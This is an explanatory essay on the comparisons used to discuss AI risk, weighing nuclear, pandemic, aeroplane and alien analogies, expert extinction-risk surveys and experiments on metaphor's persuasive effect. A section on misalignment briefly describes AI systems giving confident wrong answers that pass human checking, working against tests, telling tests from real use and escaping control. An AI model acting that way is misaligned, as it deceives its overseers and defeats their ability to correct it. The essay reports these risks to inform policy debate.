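# Comparing AI Risk to Nuclear Weapons, Pandemics, Climate Change and Tobacco

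## AI risk and the comparisons people make

Comparisons with older dangers and technologies are among the most common ways to explain what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to the world. Scientists, executives, campaigners and politicians have compared it to the atomic bomb, pandemics, climate change, cigarette companies, electricity, fire and aliens. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023), a survey of expert, official and public debate published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 such comparisons and, for most of them, the policy questions they make prominent.

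Comparing AI to something familiar also suggests what to do about it. Calling AI the new atomic bomb suggests treaties and inspectors, or a crash programme to build it first, while calling it the new electricity suggests connecting everyone to it. A comparison's *implied policy* is the response it suggests without any argument for it. Its *source case* is the familiar thing AI is compared to, such as the atomic bomb or electricity.

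### Analogy, metaphor and frame

An *analogy* is a comparison that picks out respects in which two things seem alike. An argument by analogy infers a further similarity from the known ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: S is similar to T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or something similar. For example, someone might argue that nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, that an international agency inspects nuclear sites, and that an international agency could therefore inspect AI laboratories.

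A conclusion drawn by analogy is never certain, and sometimes the analogy barely supports it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and that several have moons, and concluded that they might well have inhabitants. The similarities were real, but the inference was weak because a planet can have all of them and still be lifeless.

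A *metaphor* speaks of one thing as though it were another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor*, Romeo calls Juliet the sun, rather than saying she resembles it, and leaves the audience to work out the rest. Metaphors are also common in AI policy. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on 30 November 2026 for a "speed limit" on AI development. The phrase likens AI research to driving, which suggests that there is a safe speed and an authority entitled to fine those who exceed it.

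Familiar metaphors are easy to miss. Responding to a headline in which Amodei warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path, the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe asked why we don't take another one. His remark appears in Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*. Maas treats "metaphor" and "analogy" as more or less interchangeable because people seem to process them in similar ways, and for most purposes the word "comparison" covers both.

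A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some causes, culprits and remedies over others. It need not contain a comparison. Entman's *Framing* (1993) lists four things a frame can supply: a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Its example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which presented a distant civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy. Similarly, a newspaper that reports each new AI model as a lap in a race with China presents falling behind as the problem and building faster as the remedy.

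A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the experimenters described the safe programme as saving 200 lives, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, but 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die under it.

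### Misuse, misalignment and careless rivalry

People who warn about AI have three different dangers in mind, and a comparison that suits one of them may suit another badly.

*Misuse* means people using an AI system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. It also found that several developers had added safeguards to models released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons.

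*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine a system whose confident answers pass human checking even though the system has the information that they are wrong. They distinguish this from an ordinary mistake, such as an AI agent burning out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Careful testing is the main remedy for mistakes, but it may not be for misalignment, because a misaligned system works against the test. The feared outcome is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, but reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. That November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its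 next model by at least six weeks. According to Landymore, Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The remaining danger can arise without malicious people or rogue AI, when companies or countries cut corners for fear that their rivals might do so and get ahead. Bengio and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which competitors keep reducing safety precautions, quality standards or oversight to gain an advantage. Shah and colleagues class it as a *structural risk*, a harm that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which even spending on safety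 can raise the total risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. In that model, the race is especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched.

Reducing one AI risk can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will do it for bad people too. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until such methods exist, a speaker whose comparison brings to mind only misuse by terrorists, or only misalignment, may win support for measures that do little about the other risk.

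All three dangers grow as AI systems become more capable. The extreme case is *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe AI vastly better than humans at "nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" such tasks, but the accompanying announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses only "most". A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter ones, so it matters which one a speaker means. The term is now used well beyond academia. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI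 laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI exceeds human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase.

### The sentence of May 2023

The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show people who had such concerns how many others shared them. Pollsters have since asked the public about the statement.

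The Center for AI Safety's statement compares very little. It ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but it does not claim that AI works like a virus or a warhead, and it names no culprit and no treaty. Of Entman's four elements of a frame, it supplies a problem and barely a remedy. This lack of detail probably made it easier for so many people with different views to sign. The press release went further. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, then added two proper analogies: AI researchers needed the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed, and pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19 either. He also argued that the world had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and should put the same effort into AI.

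The sentence has lasted. On a forum page titled *Statement on AI Extinction*, one reviewer reports showing it on a slide in almost every talk to charities, business leaders or government officials. Campaigners can also make their case without a comparison, and sometimes should. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes as building on the earlier one, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. It lists feared harms, from economic obsolescence to extinction, without comparing AI to another risk.

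### The main source cases

Most of the comparisons in public debate draw on a small stock.

| Source case | Who tends to use it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project, Sputnik | Advocates of a national race, above all in the United States | Public money and urgency, to arrive before a rival |
| Nuclear arms control | Governance researchers, some heads of AI companies | An international inspectorate, treaties, limits on key materials |
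| Pandemics and engineered pathogens | AI safety and biosecurity specialists | Preparing before the first disaster; containment |
| Climate change | Scientists and campaigners for global agreements | Shared scientific assessment of a harm that crosses borders |
| Tobacco, oil and social media companies | Critics of the industry | Legal liability, and distrust of what companies publish about their own products |
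| An asteroid strike | Campaigners who fear extinction | Setting rivalries aside against a common threat |
| An alien arrival | Researchers worried about misalignment | Showing that a mind may be capable and not at all human |
| Electricity, fire, the printing press | Executives, economists, people who see AI as an ordinary technology | Wide adoption and ordinary regulation |
| Y2K, the date fault in computers feared at the turn of 2000 | Sceptics of catastrophe | Calm, and suspicion of alarm |

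The nuclear comparisons are the most extensively documented. Hatz finds proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and for a government-led effort modeled on the Manhattan Project. People who want to restrain AI and people who want to use it to get ahead of rivals therefore both draw on nuclear history. Hatz also defends the comparison against the standard objection that a bomb is a narrow weapon while AI has uses across the economy. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because the two differ is itself useful.

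Comparing AI to pandemics, climate change or asteroids is a *hazard comparison*, which likens AI to a dangerous thing that has no aims of its own. Comparing it to electricity or Y2K is a *normalising comparison*, which likens AI to a technology or a scare that society absorbed without catastrophe. Hazard comparisons work fairly well for misuse, where a person causes the harm, as when someone releases a virus. For misalignment, they leave out *agency*, the capacity to choose actions towards a goal and adapt when something gets in the way. An asteroid does not change course when people build a defence. People who fear misalignment therefore often compare AI to aliens, which, on Maas's list, draws attention to inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception.

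### Who has to choose

Campaigners openly choose comparisons to win support, while officials more often inherit them. Participants in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, reasoned about the subject through analogies to other technologies, institutions and policy fields. Inherited comparisons can shape institutions. In Maas's example, the American military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space, and this supported a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. Courts must also choose between comparisons. In copyright suits over AI image generators, plaintiffs have called the programs collage tools that paste together stored pictures, which makes copying look obvious. Others have likened them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work, which makes copying look less obvious.

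A comparison is wrong if it asserts something false about the technology. Maas holds that no comparison is simply wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, but elsewhere grants that a comparison can mislead by alleging traits that do not exist. The practical advice holds up better. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarizes it for officials, advising them to consider which features a metaphor emphasizes and which it hides.

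Journalists have to do more than avoid slanted words. Entman argues that a reporter can follow every rule of objectivity and still pass on one dominant frame, because a few opposing facts scattered through a story do not give readers a rival account. The remedy is to make at least two interpretations equally easy for an inattentive reader to notice. For a story about an "AI arms race", that would mean giving an account of the shared danger as much prominence as the contest, instead of only adding a sceptical quotation in the last paragraph.

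Pupils also bring their own comparisons to class. In one study gathered in Making Science Public, Vietnamese teachers described generative AI as a magic key, a diligent assistant and a double-edged sword. Other studies gathered there found that human-like and social metaphors contribute to excessive trust in AI. Some educators now have students analyse such metaphors.

The sensible order of work is much the same for all of them. The first step is to write down which parts of the source case correspond to which parts of the AI case, and which have no counterpart. The second is to form a realistic idea of how far any comparison can shift an audience. Kahneman and Tversky's reversal is a poor guide to this, because nobody has a settled opinion about an invented disease. It makes sense to choose a source case only after these two steps, with a particular danger and remedy in mind. The next steps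 are to check what the chosen case hides, above all whether it hides that an AI system can act, and to look up what researchers have found when they tested similar comparisons on real audiences. The last step is to try the comparison on some of the people it is meant for and ask them what they think should be done about AI.

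## Taking a comparison apart

Anyone can check a comparison with a pen and a sheet of paper, in five steps.

1. State in one sentence the point that the comparison should make.
2. Write the parts of the source case in one column and the corresponding parts of the AI case in another. This list is the comparison's *mapping*.
3. Mark each pair as matching, not matching or unknown.
4. Write down the culprit, the remedy and the degree of urgency that the comparison implies.
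5. Ask whether the remedy rests on a matching pair.

Any two things being compared will differ in some ways, so finding one difference proves little. A difference matters when the remedy depends on the two being alike in that respect. Amodei's "speed limit" on AI development makes sense even though AI does not physically resemble a car. But it needs some equivalent of a speedometer to measure the pace of development, because no authority can enforce a limit on something it cannot measure.

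### Relations matter more than resemblance

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an explanation of why some similarities count for more than others. Her *structure-mapping theory* holds that people who draw an analogy carry over the relations between things and drop the things' own features. In one of her examples, which compares an atom to the solar system, people don't infer that the nucleus is yellow and hot like the sun. They infer that it attracts the electrons, outweighs them and has them revolving around it, as the sun does with the planets.

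People also leave some relations out of a comparison. The sun is hotter than the planets, but people who compare an atom to the solar system don't conclude that the nucleus is hotter than the electrons. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a system of causes. Attraction and the difference in mass help explain the orbits, but temperature does not.

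Most rows of a mapping should therefore describe relations, such as who warns whom, who bears the harm and who could prevent it. But a neat system of relations can still be false. Physicists long ago gave up the idea that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, though the comparison is still easy to follow. So the third step, checking each pair against the facts, is necessary.

### The aeroplane and its engineers

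In March 2023 the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by the historian Yuval Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone. They wrote that AI companies were racing "to put all of humanity on that plane". The forum post *Video Link* reports that when Raskin put this scenario to the American news anchor Lester Holt, Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!"

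The point, in one sentence, is that people refuse a 10 percent risk of death in ordinary life and should not accept one from AI. The mapping looks like this:

| Aeroplane | AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers warn, and the airline boards passengers anyway | Researchers warn, and companies build more capable AI anyway | Matching |
| The engineers built this plane | The researchers had published conference papers | Not matching |
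| Half of them say 10 percent | Nearly half said 10 percent or more | Matching, roughly |
| Records of past flights show how often planes crash | Nobody has a record of past superintelligences | Not matching |
| The plane leaves today | The survey question gave no date | Not matching |
| A passenger can stay at the gate | Nobody can stay out of a world with advanced AI | Not matching |
| Inspectors can certify a plane as safe | Inspectors might be able to certify a superintelligence | Unknown |

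### Where the 10 percent comes from

The figure comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences, and 738 answered at least some questions. Harari and his co-authors described the respondents as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts selected them for their conference papers, wherever they worked.

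All survey respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst effect, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", got a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14 percent. About 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, which is probably where the "half" of engineers in the aeroplane comparison comes from. The comparison leaves out the quarter of respondents who gave it zero.

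The essay, however, used the wording of two other questions, which AI Impacts put to small random groups. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of its 149 answers was 5 percent. The other asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, and the median of its 162 answers was 10 percent. So half of the people who answered the second question did give 10 percent or more, but only 162 people answered it, not 700. The result is also odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome and cannot be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts suggests that the two groups may have differed by chance, or that people find a specific story more believable than a general one.

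Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* checked the survey's anonymised data and called the claim about half of 700 researchers false. The headcount is wrong, but the proportion is close. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains that respondents did not skip the extinction questions. The survey assigned each person one version at random, so the small group that answered each version still represents everyone who took part. The larger 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, produced much the same numbers. Its general extinction question had 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. A careful speaker could say "four or five engineers in ten". AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not released the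 results when Grace wrote.

Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard talk nearly the same question, and their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer from 241 AI models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Grace found a weaker pattern. People in her survey who had barely thought about the social effects of very capable AI still gave a median of 5 percent, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

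Wording may matter even more than the choice of audience. Grace describes an experiment in which Karger and colleagues showed people the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that nobody else has found this effect, and that a person who means one in a million would type 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Her reply reasonably defends the claim that many researchers take the danger seriously. It supports the exact number less well, and Grace calls the answers rough estimates.

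### Crash rates and degrees of belief

An airline's crash rate is calculated by counting crashes. *Airliner Crashes that Shouldn't Have Happened* describes a hypothetical airliner that has one fatal crash in every 300,000 take-offs. Each plane takes off about a thousand times a year, so a fleet of 300 would lose about one plane a year, and anyone could check the rate by counting crashes over time. A plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing per take-off would be 30,000 times as dangerous.

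A researcher's 10 percent is a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly someone believes that something will happen. It is not calculated from a record of earlier cases. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that people inside a laboratory may use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm. The figure may also include a guess about politics. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that a high estimate can reflect an expectation that people will fail to act. Listeners who take it for a fact about the technology may give up on preventing a disaster that could have been avoided, whereas passengers' opinions don't change an aeroplane's crash rate.

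*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the difference is only one of degree. The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, had no large trials to draw on either, and risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested expert estimates. This seems right. But the *Challenger* engineers could point to the part they feared would fail, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which stiffened in the cold. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking the AI Impacts survey, complained that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. A speaker who uses the aeroplane comparison should be ready to explain how AI could cause extinction.

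The comparison still holds if the risk is lower. If half the engineers say the chance of dying is 10 percent and the rest say zero, a passenger who trusts them all equally should expect a 5 percent chance of dying, and would still be mad to board.

### Who is at the gate

Holt's answer was easy because staying behind would have saved him. A person who refuses to use AI runs the same risk of extinction as everybody else, and a company that refuses to build it may only let its rivals build it instead. The public therefore does not have the choice posed by "Would you board?" The real decision is whether the plane should fly, and at present the companies make most of that decision themselves.

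This changes the remedy. Taken literally, the aeroplane comparison implies that a careless manufacturer is to blame, that the remedy is to stay off the plane, and that we have only minutes to decide. But people can only stay off while they are still at the gate, and the gate has no counterpart in AI. A better remedy is to ground the plane until someone independent of the manufacturer has cleared it. This relies on a part of the comparison that does match, since in both cases the specialists are worried and the company is going ahead. That supports taking the decision out of the companies' hands. It does not show that an inspector would know what to look for, and without a workable test "until it is safe" may mean a very long time. Harari and his co-authors asked for something milder, which was to move no faster than society can absorb the technology and to buy time to update institutions.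 The aeroplane illustrates that poorly, because a plane either flies or stays on the ground.

A stronger version of the comparison appeared in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI alignment team there, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Axios likened this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still did not know how to make it safe. This version is closer to the AI case because the warning comes from inside the manufacturer and gives a time frame. But airline passengers can refuse to board, while the public cannot opt out of the risk from AI, and an aircraft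 has no aims of its own, as an AI system might.

More of the engineers may also want to hold the plane. In the 2023 survey, about 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38 percent said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results do not measure a trend.

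### When a comparison passes for an argument

Even a comparison with a good mapping can do harm if listeners mistake it for evidence. Matthew Barnett, a writer on the future of AI, argued in 2024 that most analogies for AI risk give the false impression that a specific, credible model of AI lies behind them, and that people choose them selectively. His example was the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had passed on a comparison of training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but maul its keeper as an adult. Barnett asked why the comparison used a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised animal could turn on its keeper, but it gives no reason to think that AI will. Barnett wanted detailed arguments about AI itself to support that claim. He accepted analogies as explanation, but as evidence only when someone has gathered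 all the relevant cases, not just the frightening ones.

One reply was that nobody can avoid analogies, because the systems in dispute do not exist yet and cannot be examined directly. Barnett had called his own forecast, that AI systems will grow up inside human society and be trained on human data, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. A critic pointed out that this too relies on an image, that of a straight line. Others added that most people need something concrete to think about, though how much a metaphor persuades anyone has to be tested by experiment.

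Another critic thought Barnett should judge a comparison by the point it makes. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and sensible readers don't object that fields aren't made of string. Likewise, AI may resemble an alien for one purpose and a domestic animal for another. Barnett answered that a comparison can carry associations the speaker didn't intend. "Alien" makes people think of a Hollywood invader with no shared history with humans. He also found that, in circles worried about AI, people challenged "domestic animal" much more often than "alien". The critic's rule works in a careful conversation, where speakers can explain which likeness they mean, but Barnett's worry is justified for headlines and slides, which leave no room for that explanation.

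The most practical suggestion was to offer two comparisons and say where AI lies between them. The second comparison has to be one that serious opponents would accept. When Cotra's interviewer contrasted the chimpanzee comparison with the idea of AI as a tool like Google Maps, Barnett objected that few informed optimists think of AI as that kind of tool.

Surgery is a useful comparison to set beside Harari's aeroplane. A patient with a failing heart may accept a 10 percent risk of dying in surgery, because refusing is dangerous too. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases that will otherwise kill millions would compare us to that patient rather than to Harari's passenger. The disagreement is then about how bad a future without advanced AI would be, and whether waiting would make AI safer. Patients and passengers both choose to take the risk, so neither comparison fits a public that nobody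 has asked.

### Finding the rival comparison

Speakers who cannot think of a second comparison can look one up. Maas sorts his 55 into five groups, according to what each is about:

- what AI is, such as a brain, a black box, an alien or a trick
- how it works, such as an agent, an evolutionary process or a "stochastic parrot" that matches patterns without understanding
- how people relate to it, such as a tool, an animal, a slave or a being with moral claims
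- what people use it for, such as a weapon, a companion, a judge or the new electricity
- what its side effects are, such as pollution, legal confusion or a global catastrophe

Sorting comparisons this way helps show which ones conflict and which only sound opposed. A system can work by matching patterns and also serve as an army's weapon. But "tool" and "being with moral claims" do conflict, and a law that adopts one largely rejects the other.

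Maas's questions for judging a comparison include two that the five steps above don't cover: which other metaphor could have described the same feature, and which coalitions a metaphor makes possible or blocks. His account of metaphors for data shows why both matter. If data is seen as the new oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, and people overlook where it came from. If it is seen as sunlight, everyone should share it, and individual privacy gets less attention. If it is seen as labour, the people who produce it have a claim to payment, and may organise to get paid.

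## How far a metaphor can move opinion

Maas's question about coalitions assumes that a metaphor can change what people support. Psychologists have tested that assumption many times, mostly on subjects other than AI. They usually give two groups the same short text, changing only the metaphor, and ask what should be done about the problem.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. In the first, 485 students at two Californian universities read a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise from 330 murders a year to more than 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

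The researchers had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for example with a vaccine or better hygiene. The students carried these remedies over to crime. Of those who read about crime as a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about it as a virus. The rest mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

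Asking people is a poor way to find out whether a comparison swayed them. When the researchers asked the 485 students which part of the report had influenced them most, only 15 picked the metaphor. Most pointed to the crime figures, which were identical in both versions. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found an effect even on people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

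Four more experiments, run online, narrowed down the cause. Changing one word in the report's opening sentence, from "virus" to "beast", raised support for enforcement from 54 to 71 percent. When participants instead supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word, the two groups gave the same answers.

The position of the metaphor mattered too. In one experiment, participants chose which aspect of the city to investigate before giving advice. When the metaphor opened the report, 40 percent of those who read the beast version and 22 percent of those who read the virus version chose the police or the prisons. When it came in the last sentence, just before the question, it made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that an early metaphor affects how people interpret everything they read after it. "Defense systems have weakened", for example,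 suggests broken fences to someone thinking of a beast and poor immunity to someone thinking of a virus. A speaker who wants a comparison to affect how people understand a talk should therefore open with it.

The most striking claim in the 2011 paper was that changing a one-word metaphor made a bigger difference to people's answers than party affiliation did. The change shifted answers by about 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from other participants by only 8 or 9. The metaphor also had less influence on Republicans, whose answers fitted it 49 percent of the time, about what chance would produce, compared with 63 percent for everyone else.

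### Adding a plain version

Comparing crime as a beast with crime as a virus shows that the two words have different effects, but not how far either one moves people from the view they would have held without a metaphor. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, therefore added a third version, "Crime is a problem". They also wrote texts without the other figurative phrases, such as the one about weakened defence systems, to test whether the opening word's effect depended on them. In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their policy preferences both before and after reading.

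They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments, one Dutch and three American. The largest had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers scored their top two from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the plain "problem" version. Reading about crime did change people's minds, however. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before the reading to 1.15 after it, whichever version people read. A talk about AI disasters might likewise raise support for regulation whatever comparison it used, and the speaker could easily attribute the increase to the comparison.

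Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the next year in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They reanalysed the largest of the four experiments and concluded that Steen and colleagues had missed the effect because they counted one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach, as enforcement, as earlier studies had. In 2011 people rated this policy 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but in 2014 a new group rated it 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, people who read the beast metaphor were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than people who read the virus metaphor.

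Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is risky, because researchers who try enough classifications will often find one that favours their theory. In a new experiment that provided better evidence, Thibodeau and Boroditsky dropped the disputed policy and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and educational reform. Patrols were chosen by 61 percent of those who read the beast metaphor and 53 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

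Thibodeau and Boroditsky also argued that "problem" was not a neutral baseline. In a separate survey, people rated "Crime is a problem" as much less severe and far more ordinary than the beast or virus version. A researcher who replaces a metaphor with a plain word also changes the tone, and no choice of baseline entirely avoids this.

A German replication was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave 115 students and graduates a translation of the original text. Participants who read the beast version favoured enforcement more, but the difference was significant only when the researchers excluded the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of remedy equally. It also required a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

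Together, these studies suggest that the metaphor has some effect, but a much smaller one than the first experiments found. Those experiments also found that the metaphor had a larger effect than party affiliation, but the 2015 data show the reverse. The metaphor moved answers by 5 to 7 points, while Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than other participants to choose enforcement.

### What a small effect looks like

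To combine experiments that used different questions, researchers convert the results to a common measure called an *effect size*, which is how far a message moves an outcome. One version, *r*, is a correlation, which is 0 when the message makes no difference and 1 when it fully accounts for the outcome. Another, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical individual falls from the average).

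Men's heights illustrate *d*. Their standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, so if the average man in one crowd is 7 centimetres taller than the average man in another, *d* is 1, and anyone looking at the two crowds would notice. If *d* is 0.1, the averages differ by 7 millimetres, which nobody would see without measuring. On a yes-or-no question that splits an audience evenly, an effect of that size moves about 4 people in 100 from one side to the other.

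*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one average. Messages with a metaphor changed attitudes more than literal messages did, by an average of r = .07. The effect was largest, at r = .42, when a message used a single new metaphor early on, did not extend it, and dealt with a subject the audience already knew. Metaphors made speakers seem slightly more dynamic but no more competent or trustworthy.

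Later research has not changed this picture much. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, describe the effects in this meta-analysis and two newer ones as small and varied. One newer analysis combined studies from 2001 to 2015 and found r = .09. The other covered 91 experiments on political subjects, with nearly 35,000 participants, and found d = 0.11.

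The political meta-analysis also separated metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. An article uses metaphorical words when it describes the euro crisis with terms such as "casualties" and "losing ground". It uses a metaphorical concept when a comparison shapes the whole account, even in plain language, as when an election report covers only who is ahead and the candidates' tactics. The words had an average effect of 0.04 and the concepts 0.22.

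The table converts these averages into heights. The last column shows how often a man picked at random from the taller crowd would be taller than one picked at random from the other. If the crowds were identical, the figure would be 50.

| Comparison with a literal message | Effect size | Gap between average heights | Taller, out of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All metaphors, Sopory and Dillard | r = .07 | 1 cm | 54 |
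| Best conditions, Sopory and Dillard | r = .42 | 6.5 cm | 74 |
| All metaphors, studies from 2001 to 2015 | r = .09 | 1.3 cm | 55 |
| Political metaphors, all | d = 0.11 | 0.8 cm | 53 |
| Political metaphors, words only | d = 0.04 | 0.3 cm | 51 |
| Political metaphors, concepts | d = 0.22 | 1.5 cm | 56 |

An article that uses the arms race as a concept, reporting every new AI model as a gain or loss against China, will probably influence readers more than one that only uses the phrase "AI arms race" once. But some of that extra influence may come from the different facts such an article includes rather than from the metaphor.

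The conditions under which Sopory and Dillard found metaphors most persuasive rarely apply to AI. The comparison with the atomic bomb is no longer new, and few people know much about superintelligence. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors work only when people need them to understand a subject. People already understand crime, so a metaphor for it may do little, while a metaphor for something unfamiliar might do more. This theory and Sopory and Dillard's findings make opposite predictions about AI, and experiments on crime can't show which is right.

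The political meta-analysis found that metaphors affected beliefs, such as how threatening something is or who is to blame, more than attitudes, such as support for a policy (effect sizes of 0.29 and 0.10). It found no reliable effect on what people intended to do. These averages may be slightly too high, because journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations and conference papers did, which suggests that some studies that found little effect were never published in journals.

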